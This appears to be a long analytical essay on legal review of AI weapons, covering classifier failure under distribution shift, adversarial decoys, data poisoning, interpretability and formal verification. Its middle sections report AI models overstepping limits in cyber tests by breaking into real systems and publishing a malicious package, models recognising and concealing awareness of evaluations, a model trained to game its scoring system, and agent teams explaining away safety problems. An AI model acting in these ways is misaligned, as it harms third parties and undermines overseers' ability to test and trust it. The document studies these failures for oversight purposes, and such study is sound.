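Suppose the classifier mislabels one civilian vehicle in 200 by daylight and one in 20 at dusk. If a tenth of the trials took place at dusk, the trials' overall error rate is 0.95 per cent (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5). If half of the army's missions take place at dusk, the rate in the field is 2.75 per cent. A reviewer who has the separate figures can redo this sum for any mix of daylight and dusk, but cannot include snow if the trials never tested it.

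Snow might have no effect on the classifier's accuracy or might ruin it, depending on which features of a picture the network uses. As Buchan notes, even developers can't always explain why a neural network acts as it does. A network that recognises tanks partly by the sharp shadows they cast on a sunny range will lose that clue on an overcast day, and trials held only in sunshine won't reveal this dependence. Examining the network's internals might reveal it, but the most direct check is to measure performance in the new conditions.

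Object detectors, programs that find and label the objects in a picture, can become much less accurate in weather they were not trained on. In *Multiple Distribution Shift* (2025), Ngu, Taparia and colleagues simulated a drone's overhead view of a city in rain, snow, fog, dust and falling leaves. They trained a separate detector for each kind of weather and another for clear skies. In clear conditions, 75 per cent of the clear-weather detector's detections were correct. On three test sets that mixed several kinds of bad weather, the figure fell to 35, 16 and 50 per cent.

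Detectors trained on a single kind of bad weather performed better on the mixtures, and the kind made little difference. On the worst set, 40 to 46 per cent of their detections were correct. This is encouraging for a manufacturer who can't collect pictures of every possible storm, but the rate is still far too low for a weapon. Each detector was trained on only 1,000 simulated pictures, so a commercial product might do considerably better.

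Ngu and colleagues also tried rules that discard suspicious detections, such as a pedestrian who appears to overlap with a vehicle. On the worst set, the rules raised the share of the clear-weather detector's detections that were correct from 16 to 54 per cent, while the share of objects it found fell only from 14 to 13 per cent. An army should welcome that result, since it loses very few real targets and avoids many false ones.

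Image classifiers can make more mistakes in new places, even in good weather. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained three classifiers to recognise types of scene, such as coastline, in one collection of aerial photographs, then tested them on two other collections. The smallest network made fewer than 2 mistakes per 100 new pictures from the original collection, but almost 16 per 100 on one of the others. The largest network's mistakes rose from about 1 per 100 to between 8 and 9. The collections differ both in where the pictures were taken and in how, and we can't tell from these results how much each difference contributed to the extra mistakes.

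In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) assembled millions of small aerial images from New Zealand and Utah at the same resolution. They adapted an image generator to a new region using pictures labelled only for whether a vehicle was present, then trained detectors on the generated images. These detectors scored 4 to 23 per cent higher in the new region than detectors trained only on the original one, which gives some idea of how much the change of region had lowered performance. An army could collect overhead pictures of a new region fairly easily, but it would struggle to get many that show the enemy's vehicles there.

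More general models still had this problem in early 2026. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested detectors that look for any object a user names in words. The best detector scored 0.53 on the easiest aerial dataset, on a scale that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. Scores were lower on datasets with crowded scenes or tiny objects.

The most practical remedy is probably to search for conditions in which a system performs poorly and then collect real pictures of them. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) generated 5,453 artificial aerial pictures covering nine types of scene and used them to test nine vehicle detectors. They had made the detectors by training three designs on each of three collections of real pictures. All nine detectors did worse than their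 own average on city scenes, and seven did worse on industrial ones. The researchers then retrained the detectors with roughly 2,000 extra real pictures for each targeted type of scene. Scores rose in eight of the nine cases, by up to 13 points out of 100. In a comparison using one collection, adding the same number of unrelated pictures made two of the three designs worse on most scenes.

The researchers measured those gains on the artificial pictures, so the results are weaker evidence about real cities. They also used only colour pictures taken from directly overhead. A munition with a thermal camera angled towards the ground would need different test pictures. A generator will also vary only the conditions that someone thought to list.

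### Whether the model's confidence gives a warning

The munition could be programmed to hold fire when its classifier's confidence is low, but the classifier can still give a wrong label with high confidence to a kind of machine that wasn't in its training pictures. Most classifiers convert their scores into numbers that add up to 1, and developers often treat the largest as the model's confidence. Training rewards a high score for the correct label on the training pictures, but it doesn't normally teach the network to give low scores to pictures unlike any of them.

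Almansour and Tonguz measured how well a model's confidence distinguishes familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. In a random pair with one of each, the unfamiliar picture would have the lower confidence about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An alarm sensitive enough to catch 95 per cent of the unfamiliar pictures would also have gone off for 83 per cent of the familiar ones, so a munition that held fire at every alarm would rarely attack anything. Five other, more elaborate scores did little or no better.

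Checks on groups of pictures worked much better. The researchers compared batches of 16, 32 or 64 pictures with the original collection, and one statistical test detected the change reliably even with 16. A loitering munition could survey the ground for its first few minutes and abort the attack if the scenery was too unfamiliar. For this check, it would need pictures of different places rather than repeated pictures of the same lorry.

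A batch alarm shows that the pictures have changed, but the labels may still be right. The largest network still labelled more than 91 per cent of the unfamiliar pictures correctly. Engineers would have to run trials to find out how much change the classifier can tolerate. If they make the alarm too sensitive, commanders may ask for a way to turn it off. The alarm would also miss a single odd vehicle in familiar countryside, which may be the case that matters most to a lawyer.

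### An enemy who wants the classifier to fail

The failure-rate bound also assumes that scenes come up by chance, but an enemy can choose them. Suppose the classifier fails on vehicles with a certain appearance, and only one ordinary vehicle in a million looks like that. Trials will almost never reveal the weakness. An enemy who discovers it could give every vehicle in a column that appearance, and the classifier would then fail on all of them.

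The enemy may deceive the classifier by hiding a tank from it, or by making something harmless look like a tank, so that the munition strikes it and kills whoever is nearby. People fall for such tricks too. NATO aircrews attacked decoy tanks in Kosovo in 1999. But aircrews can warn each other about a decoy the same evening, while every munition with the same classifier will remain vulnerable until someone changes the software or the orders for using those munitions.

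Additional Protocol I permits camouflage and decoys but forbids perfidy, which includes pretending to have protected status in order to kill, injure or capture an enemy. A reviewer should therefore expect lawful decoys from any competent opponent, and should not assume that the enemy will always respect the ban on perfidy.

The best available check is to have an independent team try to fool the munition before the army buys it. If the team fails, that shows only that its own ideas didn't work. An enemy who recovers an unexploded munition can study it for months, so the army should repeat the exercise as it learns what the enemy is doing. Adding a different kind of sensor, such as radar, can also make deception harder, because the enemy has to fool both sensors.

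Tampering with the training data is harder to discover, because ordinary trials may miss it and inspectors would struggle to find the altered pictures. If someone slips 100 altered pictures into a training set of 100,000, an inspector who checks 300 pictures at random has a 26 per cent chance of seeing at least one. For a 95 per cent chance, the inspector would have to check about 3,000. The inspector would also have to notice that the picture had been altered.

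Manufacturers can reduce this risk by controlling who may add pictures and recording where each one came from. These precautions work best for pictures the manufacturers took themselves, because the record for pictures bought from a contractor is only as reliable as the contractor.

### Language models and the wording of a question

Some decision-support systems now use general-purpose language models. These models produce text one word or part of a word at a time, calculating a probability for each possible next one and then choosing among them. Every word in the request, and every word the model has already produced, can affect those probabilities. A small change in wording can therefore change the answer. An officer who asks "Is there evidence that the building is empty?" may get a different assessment from one who asks "Could anyone be in the building?"

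Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a serious case of this problem while testing the models' hacking skills. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which the models worked as agents, running programs and taking long series of actions without human help. The models were given a fictional target and told they had no internet access. But a configuration error had left the connection open, and they broke into real systems. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, an online library that supplies most software for the Python programming language. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

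Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic edited the evidence the model had seen and reran it from points midway through the incident. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

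An edit that changes one model's behaviour may have little effect on another's, so testers have to measure the effect separately for each model they might use. For an intelligence tool, they could word each question in many ways and report the worst answers as well as the average. The army could also make officers choose from a fixed list of questions. That would limit variation in the questions, but the intelligence reports given to the model would still vary, and the tool would lose much of the flexibility that makes a language model worth buying.

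### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic's pre-release checks had not indicated misbehaviour this severe. Such checks are becoming harder to interpret because models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, often by giving it an opportunity to misbehave.

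A model can identify a situation as a likely test and still behave normally. Anthropic's audits linked the newer model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Testers also can't rely on a model to disclose when it has identified a likely test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

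Suppose a model makes a dangerous error in 10 per cent of the cases it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 96 per cent of trials as tests, testers will see an error rate of about 0.4 per cent (0.04 × 10 per cent). They will have a 30 per cent chance of seeing no errors in 300 trials. If they see none, they would put the failure rate below 1 per cent by the usual calculation, even though the rate in real operations could be 10 per cent.

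In the hacking incidents, the models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as simulated ones. That could matter to armed forces, which often run exercises on the same networks and software they use in operations. A model that mistook a live intelligence feed for part of an exercise might be less cautious with a list of targets.

The problem also occurred without a misconfigured connection. In a separate AISI test, the testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI researchers then recreated the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that the model frequently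 attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Weapons reviewers should do the same, even if a vendor dismisses a reckless recommendation by saying the model had recognised an exercise. The reviewer can't be sure that the model would have recognised a real operation.

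Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by using realistic material, such as old intelligence files whose correct answers are now known. They can also compare the model's behaviour in trials with its logged behaviour in service, but neither method is conclusive. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The newer models took those actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about what the improvement meant for real use. These were also hacking tests with some safeguards removed, so they don't provide an error rate for a model that summarises intelligence.

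The loitering munition's classifier doesn't have the problems with wording and recognising tests, because it takes no written instructions and cannot reason about whether it is on a test range or decide to behave better there. It may still do better on the range than in the field if, for example, the same gravel appears in the training pictures and the trials, but that is ordinary distribution shift. Deception and data tampering affect both classifiers and language models, since an enemy could also plant false reports for a language model to read. If the manufacturer replaced the classifier with a general-purpose model that took written instructions along with its pictures, the reviewer would have to consider all of these problems.

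### Parts that behave differently together

Testing components separately is cheaper than testing a whole weapon, but it can miss problems that arise between them. The munition's classifier might do well on sharp stored pictures and its airframe might fly well, but engine vibration could still blur the camera's pictures in flight. A 2019 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog lists "dependencies" within and between software components among 16 matters that reviewers of AI weapons might consider.

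The problem can be severe when the components are language-model agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. They gave the task first to a single agent, and then to a team of one manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same model.

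With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two least capable. On another task in the study, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. A tester therefore couldn't have predicted the teams' behaviour from tests of single agents, or even from tests of teams on a different task.

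Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists had already studied in people. Agents each responsible for one part of the program were less likely to check whether the whole program was safe. When they did notice a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to others. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to appoint one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and have the manager write a safety specification at the start.

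These results are relevant to a headquarters that uses several language-model agents to prepare a target list, with one reading intercepted messages, another analyzing images and a third estimating civilian harm. Each agent might pass its own tests, yet none might check whether a proposed target is a school because each relies on another's output for that. The evidence is indirect, since the study covered software and consulting tasks and used goals designed to conflict.

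The sepsis study is much less informative about a drone swarm, a group of drones that share information and coordinate their attacks. It supports the general point that tests of one unit may not predict how a group will behave. But munitions that carry only image classifiers don't divide up a written assignment or explain away a problem, so a swarm would go wrong for different reasons.

A swarm may attack wrong targets more often than a single munition would, depending on its rule for sharing targets. Suppose each of ten munitions has a 1 in 200 chance of mislabelling a particular civilian lorry as armoured, and the swarm attacks if any of them does so. If their errors are independent, the chance of a wrong attack is about 4.9 per cent (1 − 0.995¹⁰), almost ten times the rate for one munition. If they all make the same errors, it stays at 0.5 per cent. Requiring all ten to agree would help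 only to the extent that their errors differ, as with two classifiers in one weapon. The errors of munitions that use the same classifier but look from different angles will probably be somewhere between independent and identical, and tests of a single munition can't show where.

A swarm can also change the conditions in which it operates. The first strike may cover a road with smoke and burning wreckage, so the second munition has to classify vehicles in a scene unlike any in its individual trials.

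Testers would therefore have to fly the whole swarm. If each trial is a mission by ten drones, the 3,000 failure-free trials needed to support a claim of a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 become 30,000 drone flights. Even then, the result would apply only to missions with the same number of drones and the same rule for agreeing on a target.

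## What examining a model's internals can show

Testers can run every trial described so far without knowing how the classifier reaches its labels. Buchan doubts that such trials are enough for a legal review. A weapon may have an excellent test record of distinguishing civilians from combatants, but without a sound technical explanation for that record, its compliance "may be more luck than judgement". Buchan puts the burden on technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may have to restrict the weapon to defensive use or to stable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout. If those restrictions are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may have to refuse approval.

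### Does the law need an explanation?

A bad classifier will sometimes get through 300 trials by chance, and running more trials addresses that problem. But a classifier can also be right for the wrong reason, and more trials of the same kind won't reveal it. Suppose two classifiers are each tested on 3,000 civilian vehicles, all on tarmac, and make no errors. One identifies military vehicles by their turrets and tracks, and the other by the sand around them. Both classifiers have the same failure-rate bound, which holds as long as missions resemble the trials. If a bus then drives across sand, a weapon using the second classifier would attack it, because that classifier treats any vehicle on sand as military.

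Maya Krishnan's 2020 paper *Against Interpretability*, which Pedeferri (2021) summarises under the same title, argues that interpretability is the wrong thing to ask for. People usually want it as a means to something else, such as fairness or reliability, which they may be able to get in other ways. Krishnan also points out that describing what happens inside a network does not justify its output, just as describing how a person's neurons fired does not justify their answer. Krishnan concedes that the paper does not make a decisive case for giving up the concept.

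A weapons reviewer can accept the first point. The reviewer needs to know whether the munition attacks buses, and if trials with buses on sand go well, no theory of why is needed. The point about justification matters less here, because the reviewer is making a prediction. An account of the forces in a bridge doesn't justify the bridge either, but engineers use it to predict what load will bring the bridge down.

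Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, reaches a similar conclusion about soldiers. Wood argues that they can use simpler autonomous weapons ethically and legally if they know when the weapons will and won't work. Wood is also sceptical about explanations from more opaque systems. Nobody can read a weapon's explanations during a mission if it is unsupervised after launch, and a list prepared beforehand of its reactions to everything it might meet would be unmanageable. Explanations could also do harm if they lead armies to believe that someone trained on one system can safely operate another. Wood thinks explanations mainly help engineers design systems or find out why they went wrong.

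The loitering munition is the kind of weapon Wood has in mind, but its reviewer works alongside those engineers before deployment. The general fact that the classifier relies on the ground would be enough to justify a condition or new trials, even without an explanation of every dive.

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, goes further than Wood, arguing that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust and that interacting with the model as a black box is both. "Sufficient" seems too strong for the munition, since interaction will reveal the problem with sand only if someone thinks of putting a bus on sand. Grote offers a better criterion in *The Allure of Simplicity*, a paper about medicine. Grote considers opacity a problem insofar as it may undermine assurance that a model will work on new cases, or good joint decisions by doctor and machine. The munition makes its decisions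 alone, so only the first concern applies to it.

On that criterion, the two sides are closer than they seem. Article 36 requires a state to determine whether a weapon's use would be unlawful, and it does not mention explanations. The determination needs good evidence, and trials can supply most of it if the army will use the weapon only in similar conditions. The more the expected conditions differ from those of the trials, the more the reviewer needs some other reason to believe the results will hold. Buchan's fallback conditions fit this reading, because limiting a weapon to stable surroundings keeps its use within tested conditions.

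### Heat maps

A heat map is the most familiar kind of explanation for an image classifier. It starts with one picture and one label, and colours the pixels that seem to matter most for that label. The simplest version reuses the calculus from training, but asks how the score would change if each pixel changed, instead of each weight:

importance of a pixel = |∂(score for "armoured vehicle") / ∂(pixel)|

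Another version covers one area of the picture at a time with a grey patch and records how far the score falls. Suppose the "armoured vehicle" score is 0.92 with nothing covered. If the score drops to 0.88 when the vehicle is hidden but to 0.15 when the sand is hidden, the classifier is probably relying on the sand.

Heat maps show which parts of an image a network relies on, but not how it uses them. Wood repeats an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who compared two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog. One showed the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". The two maps looked almost the same, so anyone who saw only the husky map might have been falsely reassured.

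Some heat maps hardly depend on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. The randomised network could no longer recognise anything, so a map that explained its behaviour should have changed completely. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, barely changed. They mostly traced edges in the image, which people find convincing because they too would point to an object's outline. Plain gradient maps and a method called Grad-CAM passed the test.

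Later results were also discouraging, and *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) cites three as reasons for growing scepticism. In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues deleted the pixels that heat maps ranked highest, retrained the network on the damaged pictures, and found that several common methods chose pixels no better than chance. In 2022 Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to depend on planted clues. Heat maps were ineffective at exposing a clue the user didn't already know about, especially one that was hard to see, such as a blurred background. In 2024 Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a large family of these methods can do no better than guessing when used to judge whether a model relies on a particular feature. Running the model many times on altered inputs can work better.

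A reviewer can still use a heat map to form suspicions for testers to check. If several maps highlight the ground, testers can cut 400 civilian vehicles out of their pictures and paste each one onto tarmac and onto sand. If the classifier labels 2 of them as armoured on tarmac and 60 on sand, the testers know that the change of ground raised the error rate from 0.5 to 15 per cent. Because pasting leaves artificial edges, they should then check the result with real lorries parked on sand.

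For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends building models that people can follow from the start instead of relying on after-the-fact explanations. Grote also favours this approach in medicine. A munition built this way might look separately for tracks, a turret and a gun barrel, and dive only if it found at least two of them. The reviewer could read and criticise that rule. But each of the three detectors would still be a learned model, and the gun barrel detector might mistake a ladder on a roof rack for a barrel.

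### Probes for concepts

As a picture passes through the network, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for the next layer to use. A probe is a small test for a particular concept in those numbers. The simplest kind is the linear probe.

Suppose engineers want to know whether a three-neuron layer of the classifier registers snow. They run many snowy pictures through the network and average the layer's activations, which gives (0.9, 0.2, 0.4). The average for pictures without snow is (0.1, 0.2, 0.6). Subtracting the second average from the first gives a direction for snow, (0.8, 0, −0.2). To score a new picture, they multiply each of its activations by the corresponding number in that direction and add the results. A picture with activations (0.7, 0.3, 0.5) scores 0.46. The probe classes it as snowy because that is above 0.30, the score of the point halfway between the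 two averages.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about snow, but the classifier may not use it. Engineers can check by removing the snow direction from the activations and seeing whether the labels change. The probe may also have learned to detect something other than snow, such as a particular camera if all the snowy pictures came from it.

Probes use little enough computing power to run on the drone itself. The munition could hold fire whenever the probe detected snow, which would be more specific than an alarm based on low confidence. That safeguard would need separate trials, and it would protect only against conditions that someone had listed.

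### Features and circuits

Researchers who want to discover what a network has learned, without a list of concepts to look for, usually start with its parts. The smallest part is a neuron, which combines the numbers it receives into a single number called its activation. To interpret a neuron, researchers can collect the pictures or text that activate it most strongly and look for a common feature, but often there seems to be none. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *NeuronScope* (2026) still describes many neurons in language models as responding to several distinct and often unrelated patterns.

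The usual explanation was that a network with more concepts than neurons has to pack several into each. Sparse autoencoders were the main attempt to unpack them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which takes the activations *a* of the first, rewrites them as a long list of features *f*, and uses those features to rebuild a copy, *â*. Its training minimises

‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ × Σ|*fᵢ*|

The first term penalises a poor copy, and the second penalises using many features at once. The number λ sets the balance between them. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for one concept, such as caterpillar tracks.

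Researchers can then trace a circuit, a chain of features or neurons in which each affects the next. In 2025, Anthropic researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered Austin. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is much better evidence than a heat map because the researchers changed one step and got the result they had predicted. The same technique might show that a decision-support system had marked a building as military because of its street name. But the method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

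Sparse autoencoders have been disappointing in practical use. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that they were worse than simple linear probes at detecting harmful requests, particularly requests unlike those in the training data, and the team made further work on them a lower priority. Other researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and still obtained features that looked meaningful. If a vendor presents a list of features, the reviewer should ask for the same analysis of a randomised copy of the network and compare the two.

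### The 2026 findings about neurons

Several studies from late 2026 suggest that much of the field gave up too early on reading neurons directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence. One example is InceptionV1, an older image classifier whose last layer had almost no easily interpretable neurons. Cammarata improved the network's architecture without changing its size or training data, and 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

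In the result most relevant to the munition, Cammarata trained versions of the improved architecture across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that smaller ones did not mix unrelated things together. Their neurons covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. A reviewer might therefore worry instead that a small network on a cheap drone has a single neuron for all large, boxy vehicles. The manufacturer would also have to adopt this architecture, which means training a new classifier and repeating the trials.

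Cammarata's best-known figure comes from the language model Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign, or pole, separately. Roughly 90 per cent of the poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, on its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary. The 90 per cent figure depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it, and on what counts as one job.

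In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied another Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of certain neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron studied. Another model could use these descriptions to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though. If a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000 and its description wrongly predicts firing in 5 per cent of the others, there will be about 50 false alarms for every correct prediction. The paper acknowledges that some neurons do have multiple unrelated functions. It isn't an independent check, because Cammarata is one of its five authors.

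In November, Anthropic published more independent support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examined what a neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model fired for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases it was adding the name John. Across the samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changes to many neurons, although those neurons were generally related to the fact.

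Being able to read each neuron helps less if there are too many to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep their prediction error within the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed for each token (a word or part of a word) rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The post doesn't test the 90 per cent estimate, so Cammarata could be right about individual neurons even if the whole model remains too big for a person to follow. AI agents may be able to do much of the reading, but someone would then have to check their work.

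Descriptions of neurons also depend on the data researchers used to write them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) recalls that one original purpose of interpretability research was to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone had seen it. In pictures from the test range, a neuron in the munition's classifier might respond only to turrets. Over farmland, it might also respond to water tanks on trailers, which a description based on the range pictures would not mention. Representative pictures are therefore as important for studying neurons as for trials.

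### Searching for a planted flaw

Researchers can test whether inspection works by planting a flaw in a model and seeing who finds it. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, one group trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers. Four other teams then looked for anything concerning, without knowing what the objective was. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only put questions to the model, did not.

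This is encouraging, but the experiment was small, with only four teams and one model. The successful teams examined the model's internals, but they also searched the training data and questioned the model, so the result doesn't show how much the internals contributed. They also knew there was something to find, which a weapons reviewer doesn't.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had deliberately trained in. Neurons were usually less accurate at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for the job. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide it instead. A reviewer should therefore be wary if a vendor claims to have removed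 a dangerous capability by retraining.

A defence ministry could run a similar exercise on the munition. One team would train 20 copies of the classifier to associate a painted mark with the label "armoured vehicle", mix them with 20 clean copies, and give all 40 to the inspectors. Even if the inspectors caught every altered copy, their true miss rate could be almost 14 per cent, by the same calculation as for the 20 ambulances. If they also accused half of the clean copies, any later accusation would be weak evidence of tampering. A real saboteur might hide the mark in a way the ministry's team hadn't thought of, so the 14 per cent figure would apply only to methods like those in the exercise.

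### Proving a property

Of these methods, only formal verification can rule out a behavior. A program checks a claim about the network's outputs over a defined set of inputs, and either proves the claim, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time.

A tiny network with two input pixels, *x* and *y*, and two neurons shows how this works. The neurons output max(0, 2*x* − *y*) and max(0, *x* + *y* − 0.8), and the first output minus the second gives the margin by which "lorry" beats "armoured vehicle". In a picture of a lorry, *x* is 0.5 and *y* is 0.3. The claim is that the label stays "lorry" if each pixel changes by up to 0.1, which puts *x* between 0.4 and 0.6 and *y* between 0.2 and 0.4. The first neuron's output can't be lower than 0.4 (2 × 0.4 − 0.4), and the second's can't be higher than 0.2 (0.6 + 0.4 − 0.8). The margin is therefore at least 0.2 for all of the infinitely many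 pictures in this range.

If each pixel can change by 0.2, the same sums give a lowest margin of −0.3, and the proof fails even though the claim is still true. It fails because the calculation combined the first neuron's lowest output with the second's highest, and no single picture produces both. Verification programs address this by dividing the set into pieces and checking each one separately. Here, cutting the range of *x* into eight equal slices is enough. In a large network the number of pieces can grow very quickly, which is why size was long the main obstacle.

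In 2017 researchers at Stanford proved properties of networks with 300 neurons each, from a collision-avoidance system for drones. By 2022 an annual competition for verification programs included VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The claims to be checked ranged from the effect of changing just one of the 150,528 numbers in a picture to the effect of changing all of them slightly, and the programs could settle some of these claims.

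Those claims are much narrower than the ones a lawyer cares about. A proof about one picture of a lorry covers near-copies of that picture, but not a photograph of the same lorry from the other side. Proofs for 1,000 pictures would cover only near-copies of those pictures. They would be good evidence that the system can withstand an enemy who makes invisible changes to the camera's data, but they would not show whether it works in snow. Engineers can extend the proofs to changes they can write as a formula, such as a small rotation or a change in brightness, but not to every possible bus.

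The collision-avoidance networks were easier to verify partly because they had only five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. Engineers could state a claim that covered a whole range of real encounters. If a network steered the munition, they could try to prove that it never commands flight outside the authorised area, for any position and speed within its limits. Such a proof would be directly relevant to whether forces can limit the weapon's effects. An ordinary programmed boundary would be even easier to check, and a reviewer might reasonably ask why the manufacturer hadn't used one.

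### What a reviewer could ask for today

For the munition, the reviewer's most useful request is a study of which parts of the picture the classifier relies on. Engineers would use heat maps and neurons to look for suspicious clues, then measure each clue's effect by altering it in a few hundred pictures. A competent laboratory can do this now, and altering pictures doesn't require access to the weights. If the classifier depends on sand, the reviewer can send it back for retraining, add trials with civilian vehicles on sand, or rule out using the munition where civilians drive off the road. Tracing the fault to particular training pictures would take separate work.

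The reviewer should ask for each finding in a form that could be proved wrong. For example, a second laboratory can check the claim that "replacing the background changes fewer than 1 per cent of labels", whereas "the network attends to the vehicle" is too vague to test.

No one can yet show that the classifier has no undiscovered harmful behaviour. To do so, engineers would need a complete account of the network and a way to show that it holds for every scene the munition might encounter. Even on Cammarata's figures, a few per cent of neuron poles remain unexplained. If that share applied to a classifier with 10,000 neurons, and so 20,000 poles, between 400 and 800 poles would have no known function, and a few of them might be enough to link a painted mark to a label. For the language models in some decision-support systems, the unexplained share would be far larger.

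It is harder to decide how much credit a classifier deserves for doing well in such a study. Evidence that it recognises armoured vehicles by their turrets and tracks is a good reason to expect fewer surprises in new terrain. Because that evidence is independent of the trials, it could justify more confidence than clean trials alone. But nobody has measured how often classifiers that pass these inspections later fail in the field, so a reviewer has no sound basis for accepting 1,000 trials in place of 3,000.

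## What the record of a model's training can show

If engineers discover that the munition's classifier relies on sand, the cause is probably in its training pictures, so developmental analysis starts there. Buchan says a weapons reviewer must be able to understand training processes, among other things, and warns that a system trained on incomplete, synthetic or biased data may act unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings. Counting the training pictures may be the most useful part of this analysis, though other parts take advanced mathematics.

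### What the pictures leave out

Afina and Mannsperger (2026), in *Benchmark II*, report on a 2025 conference held by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and set out three groups of questions about training data: where it came from and in what circumstances, how people processed it and which laws apply, and how organisations can share it. A Dutch defence official told the conference that data governance takes roughly 80 per cent of the effort of making an AI system work. That is one ministry's estimate, but if it is roughly right, a reviewer who reads only the test report does not see most of the work that went into the system.

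Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard form for recording such answers in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). Developers use it to state why they collected the data, what it contains, how they labelled it and which uses to avoid.

Suppose the datasheet for the munition's classifier lists 10,000 pictures of armoured vehicles and 10,000 of lorries, and half of all the pictures show sand. These balanced totals could still include 9,500 armoured vehicles on sand and only 500 lorries on sand. A network could then label 95 per cent of the pictures correctly from the ground alone. The reviewer should therefore ask for the number of pictures in each combination of vehicle and setting, as well as the separate totals.

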